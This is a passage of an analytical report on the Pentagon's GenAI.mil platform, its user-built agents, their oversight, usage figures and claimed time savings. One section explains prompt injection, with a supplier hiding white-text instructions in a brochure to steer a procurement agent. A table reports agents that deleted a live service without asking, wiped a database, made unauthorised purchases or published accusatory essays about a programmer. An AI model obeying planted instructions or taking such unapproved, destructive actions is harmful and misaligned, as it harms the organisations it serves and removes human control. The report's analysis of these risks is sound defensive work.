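The war with Iran added to the load. A precarious ceasefire was in place by the time Glassman spoke, but he said the conflict still touched most people in the department "almost every single day". For most GenAI.mil users, the war probably meant more briefings, estimates and reports to write. In his statement to Congress, Stanley credited two other systems, the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting, with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He listed GenAI.mil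 separately.

Leaders also pressed staff to use the tools, through Hegseth's December message and a January strategy that tied future funding partly to measures of use. Officials disagreed about how much this pressure mattered. On April 23, Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov in Las Vegas that the growth had been "organic" and that the department did not prescribe how people used the tools. At a conference the same day, Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it", and told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil.

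Glassman's "pressurized" is ambiguous. He had just used the same word for the strain of the war, so he may have meant that the workload was pushing people toward the tool. "Cattle-driving" is much clearer, and it is hard to call growth organic when the secretary of defense has ordered everyone to log in. Kliger's case is stronger for agents alone. In December Hegseth told people to use AI, not to build anything, and neither Kliger nor Glassman mentioned a quota for agents. The order brought people to the platform, and a shortage of colleagues gave them a reason to stay. But an ordinary chat would have satisfied the order and helped with much of the work, so the ease of building agents is probably the main reason so many of them went on to make their own.

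## From April 2026: security approval, training and oversight of user-built agents

Staff could also build agents quickly because they apparently did not need a separate security approval for each one. Breaking Defense reported in April that the agents had an Authorization to Operate (ATO) at Impact Level 5 (IL5). This seems to be a single approval for the platform that covers each new agent as soon as its builder clicks "Create".

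The clearest public statement of this principle is the Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), a July message. It lists six shared platforms, including GenAI.mil, and exempts tools that Marines develop on them from further cybersecurity steps as long as the tools stay within the platform's authorization.

### What the approval examines

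The officials who grant an ATO at this level review, among other things, who can log in, how the system encrypts and stores files, what it logs, and how its operators respond to intrusions. As with NIPRGPT, the approval is not evidence that the answers are right. For example, the sergeant's agent broke no security rule when it attributed the slow recovery of Truck 7 to a radio failure.

When the platform launched, DefenseScoop (2025) said the certification meant that the tools were "secure and approved for operational use". That is accurate, but a busy reader could take it to mean that someone had found the tools' answers good enough to act on.

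The approving official also could not have read the agents' instructions, because their builders had not written them yet. This is normal, just as the department approves a word processor without approving every memo people write with it. The comparison fits an agent that one clerk uses for personal drafts better than one that a whole squadron consults about the rules, because most of the squadron's users depend on instructions that somebody else wrote and that they may never have read.

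The Marine Corps accepts this reasoning for personal data. Under the July message, anyone who wants to use personal or health information needs a privacy assessment and an approval for each specific use, regardless of the platform's accreditation. The message has no similar requirement for accuracy.

The authorization has not been published, so outsiders can't see what conditions it sets for agents or how it fits with Google's September listing of Agent Designer as still under review. A Pentagon official may have accepted the risk of running the tool before the Defense Information Systems Agency had finished reviewing the commercial product.

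### The Pentagon's case for moving fast

The unnamed official told Breaking Defense that the IL5 approval rests on a framework with "clear operational boundaries" and that the department was extending its existing security and governance models to AI. The official did not list the boundaries. The publicly known ones are the unclassified network, the ban on personal data and, as of May, the lack of connections to email and shared folders. The lack of connections probably prevents the most harm, but it may be temporary, since approval for those connectors was pending in September.

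Robert Malpass, the CDAO's deputy chief for intelligence, praised a test and evaluation team that had been working "tirelessly on how to evaluate" the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI. His wording suggests the team was still developing its methods. He gave no results and did not mention the agents that users build on GenAI.mil. Staff were creating about 3,000 of these agents a day, so any central team could have tested only a small sample.

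The department relies more on users to review each draft, as the Marine Corps had already told its members to do in January.

Officials also argued that waiting is itself dangerous. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the military was in a "race" with adversaries and could no longer take five to ten years to bring in something new. Malpass said he was on "team 'Go Fast'". Emil Michael recalled that the rules on using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that", according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’*.

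This is a good argument against the old way of buying software, but a poor one against small checks. Waiting ten years for a tool that drafts memos would help nobody, especially if staff turned to unapproved tools in the meantime. But a colleague could test a shared agent on three old cases in an afternoon, and delaying an agent for uniform rules by a day would give adversaries little advantage.

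### How a custom agent can go wrong

No public report describes a custom agent on GenAI.mil causing serious harm, so the reasons for concern come from how the tool works.

The most likely problem is that a hurried reviewer signs a wrong draft. INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, has described how this can happen in military command. The person keeps the authority to decide but has less time to think and works from information the AI system has already selected and framed. Office work is slower, but the AI system frames the information in a similar way. A reviewer who reads only the convoy report will find a tidy explanation involving a radio and no mention of the 25 minutes after contact returned.

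Reliability makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who finds 19 drafts out of 20 fine learns to skim, and will probably skim the flawed one too. An agent that was wrong half the time would be safer in this one respect, since reviewers would read its drafts before signing them. The staff shortage adds to the problem, because a team with too few people to write a report also has too few to check one. The basic safeguard is to compare the draft with the original notes. An office could also occasionally put a deliberate error into a draft to see whether anyone notices, much as airports show baggage screeners images of fake weapons.

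A shared agent could also reveal its attached files to people who should not see them, as can happen in Google's commercial product. If a contract specialist attached a past supplier's confidential prices to an agent that helps units write their requirements, every unit with access to the agent could ask what the supplier charged. The IL5 approval does not prevent this, because the data would reach the wrong people without leaving the approved system.

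Builders can avoid the problem by attaching only files that every user is allowed to read, or by using a connector where one is available. GenAI.mil had no sharing link in May, which was annoying but limited how far a mistake could spread.

Outsiders can also influence an agent by hiding instructions in a document it will process, a technique called prompt injection. The model receives the builder's instructions and the document as one text, so it cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the builder. For example, a supplier could add a line to its brochure, in white letters on a white page, telling any AI model to describe the company as the only one that meets the Army's needs. The market research agent at Fort Hood would receive that line with the rest of the brochure, but a contract specialist would not see it. Controls on log-ins and encryption would not stop this, because the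 supplier would not have to break into anything. An agent that writes a daily brief from public web pages has the same weakness, and a foreign intelligence service could plant hidden text in those pages.

Builders can tell an agent to treat documents only as material to analyze, which helps but is not reliable. A stronger safeguard is to give the agent no ability to act. If the Fort Hood agent cannot send email, the worst result is a misleading draft, which a specialist can check against the brochure. If it has access to email and a shared folder, a hidden instruction in a document could cause it to send the folder's contents to someone. Whether GenAI.mil screens files for such instructions is not public.

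Agents also go out of date. The airmen at Tinker Air Force Base learned to build an agent around an attached copy of a single official document. If the Air Force changes its rules on beards after the builder has moved to another base, the agent will go on citing the old rule, and a user who checks the citation against the attached file may find that it matches.

The remedy is to have agents search a library that somebody keeps current. The department took a step toward this on June 26, when the CDAO (2026) began moving the data from GAMECHANGER, its search tool for Pentagon policy, into GenAI.mil. An agent that searches such a library will find a new rule without any work by its builder, but if an agent uses an attached copy, somebody still has to replace the file. In the commercial product, some abandoned agents that run on a schedule stop as a side effect when their credentials expire,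 but this doesn't stop agents that people open by hand.

Copying makes every other fault harder to correct. If the Fort Hood brigade passes its instructions to ten offices and later finds a mistake in them, it can fix its own agent in a minute, but it has to find the other ten and persuade their owners, some of whom will have changed jobs, to fix theirs. An intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but conceded that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

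That may be too pessimistic. At half an hour each, reviewing 103,000 agents would take about 51,500 hours, or a year's work for 26 people. That is far too much for a small central office but little for a department of three million. Units would have much less to do if they reviewed only the agents that more than one person uses. They would first need a list of those agents, with a named owner for each and a date by which the owner must renew or delete it.

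### Failures elsewhere

Skeptics pointed to private-sector agents that had done damage. Breaking Defense described three cases in April, and Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, later told Defense One about a fourth, in which a company's agent wiped a live database. All four agents had abilities that Schaeffer did not find on GenAI.mil in May.

| Failure | What the agent had to be able to do | Possible on GenAI.mil as of May 2026? |
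|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage | Delete running software | No |
| An agent posted essays accusing a programmer of "prejudice" against AIs for rejecting its code | Publish online | It could write the essays but not post them |
| An agent running a *Wall Street Journal* vending machine bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" | Spend money | No |
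| A company's agent wiped a live database | Change or delete stored data | No |

The poor judgment behind these failures could still affect a draft. Asked to update a 40-page operating procedure, an agent might do roughly what Kiro reportedly did and rewrite the whole document, losing a safety step. But the old procedure stays in force until a person adopts the new one, so there is time to catch the mistake.

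This protection would weaken as the department connected agents to more systems. A query-only link to the War Data Platform would not let an agent wipe a database. Email access would pose a risk sooner, because an agent could send a message that nobody had read. A pause for the user's approval, as in Google's commercial product, would then become an important safeguard.

### Training

Training matters if the main safeguard is a person who checks the output, but few users had official training when Agent Designer arrived. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*, a news summary from March, reported that about 26,000 employees had completed AI training, against some 1.2 million users. In May, Stanley told Congress that the platform had delivered training to more than 30,000 people and had over 1.2 million users. The trained share was between 2 and 3 percent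 in both months.

Trained staff would have had to build more than three agents each to account for all 103,000. Some enthusiasts surely did, but untrained people probably built most of the agents. The figures may leave out the armed services' own courses, and neither source described what the training covered. Someone who has used AI models at home for two years may also judge a draft better than someone who has attended an hour-long slide presentation.

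The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) now requires every active and reserve Marine to finish an online course by December 31, 2026. That will reach many times more people than the platform's own training had by May. But the course takes about 45 minutes, is required only once, and stresses awareness over technical skill. Its stated goal is to give Marines an "intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI tools. The order doesn't mention building or testing agents. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year.

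Even 45 minutes could be useful if students spent part of it checking a draft like the convoy report against the four notes to find the sentence that none of the notes supports.

### Rules for registering, reviewing and retiring agents

No public department-wide rule requires staff to register an agent, have someone review it, or retire it. The Department of War's January strategy came closest by asking the Enterprise Agents project for a "playbook", but none is public. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) named GenAI.mil as the only one of the seven projects that the CDAO had already rolled out. By then staff had built more than 100,000 agents.

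The Marine Corps has gone further than the department, at least in its written policy. Its July message advises units to consult the Corps' AI working group and the manager responsible for their area of work before they develop anything on a shared platform, and it provides for a quarterly assessment of what they develop. The assessment is for portfolio management, which mostly means checking whether the Corps is paying for duplicate or unnecessary tools, so it could catch near-copies but not wrong answers. The message does not mention agents. Semper Admin Portal's *MARADMIN 325/26* (2026) notes that the details are in a manual that only people with a military login can open.

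Marines may still be unsure whether an agent needs approval. Semper Admin Portal's *CamoGPT and Other Approved AI Tools*, a plain-language guide to the Corps' rules, lists "deploying an AI agent for command tasks" among the actions that require coordination with headquarters, and using GenAI.mil among those that do not. A custom agent that drafts a command's reports on GenAI.mil fits both descriptions. The January order that the guide explains requires approval only for a "separate" AI capability, so the more natural reading is that Marines can go ahead. But that order predates Agent Designer and was written for a different kind of project.

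ExecutiveGov reported that an Army memo requires the owners of AI and low-code systems to keep users' prompts and the resulting content as official records. An investigator could use these records to trace a bad fuel estimate to the conversation that produced it. To find out why the agent made the mistake, the investigator would also need the instructions the agent was using that day, because the builder might have changed them since.

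In an article it sponsored on the Defense One website in November, Google promises three steps for leaders to "safely scale agents", but readers must fill in a form with their name, employer and job to see them. The half-million figure is in the part of the page that doesn't require the form.

### Audits

Neither of the government's main watchdogs has published an audit of GenAI.mil's custom agents. The most relevant work is *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, released on October 14, 2026. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy.

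GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks. The survey ended in August 2025, almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, and ten cases are too few to represent the department. Still, the organizations had chosen these uses to describe to an auditor, and an agent that a clerk builds for weekly reports is unlikely to get closer attention.

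The report also suggests that the department is far from having a register of agents. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, and that the true number was probably higher. A use is broader than an agent, and all of GenAI.mil might count as one. But the office was still looking for uses missing from its list, so it was not ready to list 103,000 agents two months later.

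That office was also short of people. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring after its move under Michael. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that one of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist. Shanahan's criticism of that move seems stronger in light of this shortage than it did when GenAI.mil launched within four months. The reorganized CDAO made a product available to three million people but could not staff the team meant to make such products trustworthy.

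The department leaves most of the practical work on Responsible AI to the armed services and agencies. This can work with a small central team, but it makes coordination more important, and coordination had also lapsed. The council through which the services share problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

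In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO was overdue in writing AI policy, and that the delay had caused confusion between the CDAO and the department's chief information officer over who was responsible for what. On June 29, 2026, the same office, now the DoW Office of Inspector General, announced in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) that it would check whether the department had acted on that report and four others. The announcement does not name GenAI.mil, but the inspectors may revise their objective as they go.

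## June 2026 onward: how many people use the platform and what time it saves

Auditors had not yet examined GenAI.mil's custom agents, but officials often spoke about the platform's popularity. From June onward, officials gave user figures ranging from half a million to more than two million, mainly because they were counting different things. Most likely, at least 1.7 million people had tried GenAI.mil by September and about half a million of them used it nearly every day. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time it saved them.

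### What each user figure counts

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts, in the words of whoever gave it | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | Emil Michael |
| June 23 | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" GenAI.mil | The CDAO |
| June 30 | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Cameron Stanley |
| August 13 | 1.7 million | "Active users" | Joshua Marcuse of Google |
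| September 22 | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" GenAI.mil | James Mazol |
| September 22 | About half a million | People using generative AI "pretty much every day" | James Mazol |
| September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Cameron Stanley |
| November | 1.7 million | "Daily users" | Google Public Sector |

Michael said at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) referred to 1.5 million "daily users" of GenAI.mil.

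That is very unlikely. On June 23 the CDAO announced that over 1.6 million people had used the platform since its launch. For both figures to be right, more than nine in ten of those people would have to use it daily, but the total includes people who logged in only once, in December, to check whether the pop-up was real.

The number of prompts is also evidence against it. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported official figures in May of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in more than five months, or roughly half a million prompts per working day across the department. So at most about half a million people entered a prompt on an average working day, and fewer if many of them entered several. Daily use may well have been higher by June, but it would have to be three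 times that average to match Michael's figure.

Michael probably took his 1.5 million from the running total of unique users and added "every day" loosely. Officials had been giving out that total since February. It was 1.3 million in May and over 1.6 million in late June, and his figure falls between the two.

Google's figure has the same problem. In November, Google Public Sector wrote that Gemini had reached 1.7 million daily users through GenAI.mil, in *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a download page it sponsored on Defense One's website. The number goes back at least to June 30, when Stanley spoke at a technology conference in Washington. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users without claiming that they used it daily, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, rounded the number up to 1.7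 million.

In August, Marcuse, the director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, called the same 1.7 million "active users" in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS. "Active" usually means that someone has used a product within a set period, such as the past month, but he didn't specify one. He also wrote that users had processed more than 11 million documents, or six or seven per user in eight months. Many prompts need no document, so this is weaker evidence than the prompt count, but it hardly suggests that the workforce relies on the platform every day.

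Mazol's account, which Harper reported from a conference in September, is the most useful because it separates people who have tried the platform from people who depend on it. He called the half million "power users". They made up about 29 percent of everyone who had used GenAI.mil and one in six of the department's three million personnel. He said only that they "seem to be" using generative AI almost daily, and he did not explain how they were counted.

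Two days after Mazol gave a total of 1.7 million users, Graham (2026) reported the highest figure yet in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures contradict each other, because the number of people who use a platform in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it.

Mazol's total may have been out of date. It matched the one Stanley had given twelve weeks earlier, and the count had grown by almost 400,000 in the six weeks before that, so it is unlikely to have suddenly stopped growing in July. ChatGPT and Grok may also have drawn in new users after they arrived on August 31. But even if Mazol's total was out of date, two million users in a week would be two thirds of the department, which Glassman had noted in April employs many mechanics and other people who don't spend their days at a computer.

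The two million may also have been log-ins rather than people. Half a million power users who each logged in on four days would produce two million log-ins. This would reconcile the two officials' statements, but there is no public confirmation, and a real surge of curiosity about the new models is also possible.

The share of the workforce using the platform depends on which workforce total is used. Mazol spoke of 3 million personnel and Michael of 3.5 million, while Marcuse's statement that 1.7 million users were more than 42 percent of the "total defense population" implies about 4 million. With these totals, 1.7 million users would be about 57, 49 or 42 percent of the department.

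### The starting figure of 80,000

Officials give different dates for the 80,000-user baseline they use to measure the platform's growth. Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Mazol gave roughly the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. Constantin presented it as the number of people using GenAI.mil at its launch, although neither Michael nor Mazol had tied it to that platform.

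The figure may come from an older count. In September 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory said that more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) had experimented with NIPRGPT, according to Military Times' *Air Force's ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (2024). No official has said so, and the match could be a coincidence. If that count is the source, the figure was already old on either official's date and covered only one tool in one military department.

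The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting point. The headline of Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, is based on growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million users. But by the Air Force's count, NIPRGPT alone had already reached 700,000 users, and growth from that number to 1.5 million is an increase of 114 percent.

That comparison is fairer because both numbers seem to count everyone who ever tried the tool. If the 80,000 were regular users, the fair comparison is with Mazol's half million, which is about six times as many. That would still be impressive growth for an office tool, though some of the growth came from an order to log in.

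### What officials say about time saved

Michael's example of time saved was an annual report to Congress. Speaking as an imagined employee who has just discovered what AI can do, he described loading "all the papers" into the system and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200. He named no specific report or office, so the round numbers are best read as an illustration. The task doesn't require a custom agent, since anyone can upload papers to the ordinary chatbot and ask for a draft.

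If he was right about every such report, the department would save 195 hours on each. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Rogelberg cites. The total saving would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time staff. The offices that write the reports would notice, but the saving would be small for a department of three million people. Some of the 200 hours presumably also goes into collecting facts and getting other offices to agree on the wording, which a quick draft doesn't do.

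Glassman's example is an actual report that he told a short-handed team to write with GenAI.mil, though he didn't name it either. He said the team told him about a week later that it was "the best report we've written in the past five years", DefenseScoop reported in April.

Glassman did not say how long the report used to take, so this is mainly a claim about quality. The people who wrote the report made that judgment, and they were reporting to the official who had told them to use the tool. They may have been right, since someone who has written the same report for five years can compare the versions well, but a reader in Congress would have been a better judge of its usefulness.

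Glassman did not mention a custom agent in the story, and the team may just as well have used the chatbot. Collins (2026) nevertheless used the story in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* to illustrate how 100,000 agents were relieving the department's workload.

The CDAO made the broadest claim in its June announcement, where it said that personnel were "cutting many tasks from months to days". It gave no example of such a task and no method of measurement, and the claim covered the whole platform, chatbot and agents together. The CDAO also said there that the policy search tool GAMECHANGER often cut research "from months down to hours". The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems (2026).

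Claims like these can be true and still exaggerate the time saved, because they don't distinguish working time from waiting time. A document that takes three months to leave an office may have sat in people's inboxes for ten weeks. If AI cuts the writing from three days to one, the office saves two days of work, and it saves months only if approvals get faster too.

Marcuse wrote that defense employees and contractors already reported finishing tasks in minutes that used to take days or even weeks. He did not name the employees or the tasks, and his company sells the product.

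Stanley told Congress in May that the department's agents "reduce costs", without saying by how much. That claim at least concerns agents.

The GenAI.mil Task Force, led by Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh, sends technical experts into military units to fit AI into their routines. According to Collins, its members deployed agents at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, while working inside the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. An official LinkedIn post described the purpose as reducing workflows "from days to minutes".

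Collins gives no before-and-after figures and does not say which workflows the experts changed. Even a good result at Fort Bragg would be a poor guide to what the average custom agent saves. The task force finished first among 57 teams in a software-building competition, so its members are much better at building agents than a clerk who tries Agent Designer for an afternoon. But such a team is well placed to measure savings, because it could time a unit's routine for a week before introducing an agent and again a month later.

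The most specific timing comes from an account that members of a 101st Airborne Division brigade staff wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the staff talked through an operation for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed the conversation. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders had produced a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's operations order.

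Someone at least timed the work in this example, but the time covers only a first draft, and correct formatting is the easiest part to get right. It is also unclear whether the tool ran on GenAI.mil, so the example is better evidence of what AI can do for a military staff than of what the department's platform has done.

The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a Wharton School report, describes much larger potential productivity gains, of up to 17 percent across military and civilian jobs. That would be almost seven hours per person in a 40-hour week. The figure is a projection, and nobody has observed a gain of that size on GenAI.mil.

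### Whether the work is any good

Saving time on a report is worth little if the report gets worse, and Rogelberg wrote in June that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon's AI-assisted work was any good. The department did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

This doubt rests on evidence from other workplaces. Analysts cited in the article found that AI saved workers up to an hour a day but raised productivity only modestly or not at all, and they blamed the small gains on low adoption. In a survey by the software company WalkMe, more than half of workers said they had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9 percent trusted AI with complex tasks.

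None of this shows that the Pentagon's reports are bad. If low adoption limits productivity, the department might even do better than most companies, since about half its staff have tried the tool. But the evidence that the reports are good is just as weak, since it consists largely of Glassman's anecdote. Congress receives these reports every year, so its staff could compare one written with AI against earlier ones, but no such comparison is public.

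In April, two months before the Fortune article, Glassman told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. He compared measuring them to measuring what offices had gained by replacing typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. He also said that he cared less about the share of staff using the platform than about the efficiencies it produced.

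He has a point about the department as a whole, because people who work faster may write more, check more carefully or go home on time, and no single number captures all three. But many individual tasks are easy to measure. An office could write ten routine reports with an agent and ten without, record the hours including corrections, and have a reviewer grade them without knowing which were which. This would take someone a few weeks, and the January strategy already required the CDAO to measure how AI systems affected missions.

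Michael said at the Hudson Institute that the department does "case studies" of what people use the platform for. The department could also use these to record how long tasks take, but it has not published any such timings.

### What researchers measured among programmers

Programmers are easier to study because their tools record nearly everything they produce. Two studies from 2026 show how much the results can depend on what researchers count.

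According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Almost all the published figures for GenAI.mil measure activity. Prompts, uploaded documents and agent sessions are comparable to code, a report that an official signs is comparable to a software release, and a report that changes somebody's decision is comparable to a download. If the Pentagon is anything like the software industry, the number of useful reports has grown much more slowly than the number of prompts.

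*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) is more encouraging. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence that people ordered to use AI can produce more without an obvious loss of quality, which is roughly what Pentagon leaders hope for.

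It transfers only partly to office work. Programmers can run tests on a change, and a bad one often breaks the software. If the transport company's after-action report blames the wrong cause for the slow recovery of Truck 7, nobody may ever notice, so a low rate of corrections would mean less at the Pentagon than at a software firm. Developers ordered to double their output can also split their work into smaller changes, and an office that wants to look busy can split its reports the same way.

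### A rough estimate for custom agents

Nobody has measured how much time custom agents save, so any estimate has to rest on an assumption. An official told Breaking Defense in April that users were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week. If each session saved 10 minutes, after subtracting the time spent checking the result, the total would be about 30,000 hours a week. The 10-minute figure is only meant to be plausible for a short draft or a quick lookup.

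The total saving would be 1.8 million minutes, or 30,000 hours, a week. That is the work of 750 full-time staff at 40 hours each. Spread across three million personnel, it would be 36 seconds per person per week.

Both descriptions are accurate, so an official could use one to praise the program or the other to mock it. Some people also benefit more than the average suggests. A clerk who opened an agent every working day would save 50 minutes a week, which would easily justify spending an afternoon building it.

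The estimate depends as much on the session count as on the 10 minutes, and the session count is uncertain. CDO Magazine reported more than 870,000 agent sessions in late May, but the official had already given Breaking Defense a total of 1.1 million in mid-April. A running total cannot fall, so the later figure was either out of date or based on a different definition. If 870,000 was the total for the ten weeks or so since Agent Designer launched, the average was about 84,000 sessions a week, and the estimated saving falls to the work of about 350 people. Use may also have grown considerably since the spring, which would raise the estimate.

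Most of the time GenAI.mil saves probably comes from the ordinary chatbot rather than from agents. Even if the 870,000 agent sessions took ten prompts each, they would account for less than a sixth of the 57 million prompts, though agents had been available for less than half of the period in which those prompts were sent. If Mazol's half million power users each saved 10 minutes per working day using any of the platform's tools, they would save about 417,000 hours a week, almost 14 times the estimate for agents.

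The 10 minutes could also be an overestimate. An agent that drafts a two-page report in one minute may save its user half an hour of typing. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking the draft against the notes, the saving falls to about 10 minutes, and a phone call to correct one wrong fact can use up the rest. Users who skip the check keep the whole half hour, so they would appear more efficient in a record of time saved than users who check.

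## August 2026 onward: more AI models, classified networks and scarce computing power

Until August 31, 2026, anyone building an agent on GenAI.mil had to use Google's software. That day the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for military staff, and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's Starshield AI. A department official said the aim was to prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer depends too heavily on one supplier to leave easily (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

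Grok and ChatGPT both arrived late. Hegseth said in January that Grok would go live "later this month", Lopez reported, but it took another seven months. The department gave no date when it announced ChatGPT in February, according to DefenseScoop. In June an OpenAI official promised it for "early July", Defense One reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026), but it arrived about eight weeks after that.

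Security testing causes at least some of the delay. A former defense official who took part in such tests described the process in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, which involves finding computing resources and tracking users and their security conditions. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

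This took far longer than the January strategy allowed. Hegseth had told the CDAO to offer new models within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT Mil opened with version 5.4, although OpenAI had put the newer GPT-5.5 on Amazon's cloud in June. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that version 5.6 would follow soon. Still, seven months is quick by Pentagon standards. Stanley said that an Authorization to Operate can take up to two years, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Someone who drafts memos loses little by using a model that is one version old, and a proper security test is worth that delay.

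### What the new models offer

At the launch, the Department of War said ChatGPT Mil centers on "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs", with more features to come. Grok has a fast mode, an expert mode and one that chooses automatically. It also has reusable "playbooks", which the department said would "capture and scale institutional knowledge". Like Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok are approved for CUI at IL5.

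The defense official who spoke to Nextgov preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. Staff can now run the same task through several models and decide for themselves. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez called this a chance for a "first, second and third opinion" and noted that the department offers free training on each product.

ChatGPT could help the contracting brigade at Fort Hood by reviewing the work statements that a Gemini agent had drafted. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models share some weaknesses. All three models might fail to flag the claim that a radio failure delayed the recovery of Truck 7, because it is plausible.

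In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, described another benefit. Users who compare answers from several models learn that the models differ in accuracy and speed. She also wanted the department to train people against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. People would probably learn this faster by seeing two models disagree about a fuel estimate than by reading a slide about it.

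OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI suggested uses closer to office work, such as reconciling supply and maintenance updates or planning disaster response with civilian agencies.

### Custom GPTs and what counts as an agent

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with instructions and, if needed, files. The transport company's sergeant could build the after-action agent as a custom GPT in a few minutes by pasting in the same instructions and attaching the same template. It would do the same job, so it would be as much an agent as the original.

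This makes agents harder to count. Google can count what people build in Agent Designer, but it has no obvious way to count custom GPTs on OpenAI's software. A Pentagon total could include those GPTs and perhaps Grok's playbooks. If the sergeant builds the same assistant in Agent Designer and OpenAI's software to see which drafts better, a combined total would rise by two, although the company gained one useful tool. Any figure from after August 31 therefore needs a list of the products it covers.

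People also disagree about what counts as an agent. In September, an official with access to GenAI.mil complained, "I can't build agents", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Seven weeks earlier, the CDAO had been teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents on the platform. The official may not have known about Agent Designer, but the rest of the complaint suggests a stricter definition. The official said GenAI.mil could not work inside their inbox and had no API, a connection that lets other software use a model. The official also claimed to do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude, what took four hours on government systems.

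The lack of an API probably also rules out using a program to copy agents in bulk to another supplier, so owners have to move each one by hand. The instructions and files are easy to move because the instructions are in ordinary English and the files can be reused. The launch announcement for ChatGPT Mil did not mention sub-agents or scheduled runs, so an agent that depends on them may have no equivalent there. The owner would also have to share the new version with colleagues again.

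Then the owner has to test it, because two models can follow the same instructions differently. Gemini and ChatGPT, for example, might differ on whether to write CHECK at every gap in the notes or only at the serious ones. The Pentagon faced a larger version of this problem when it began removing Claude from its classified systems. One expert told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models", but the magazine described the transition for military personnel as complex.

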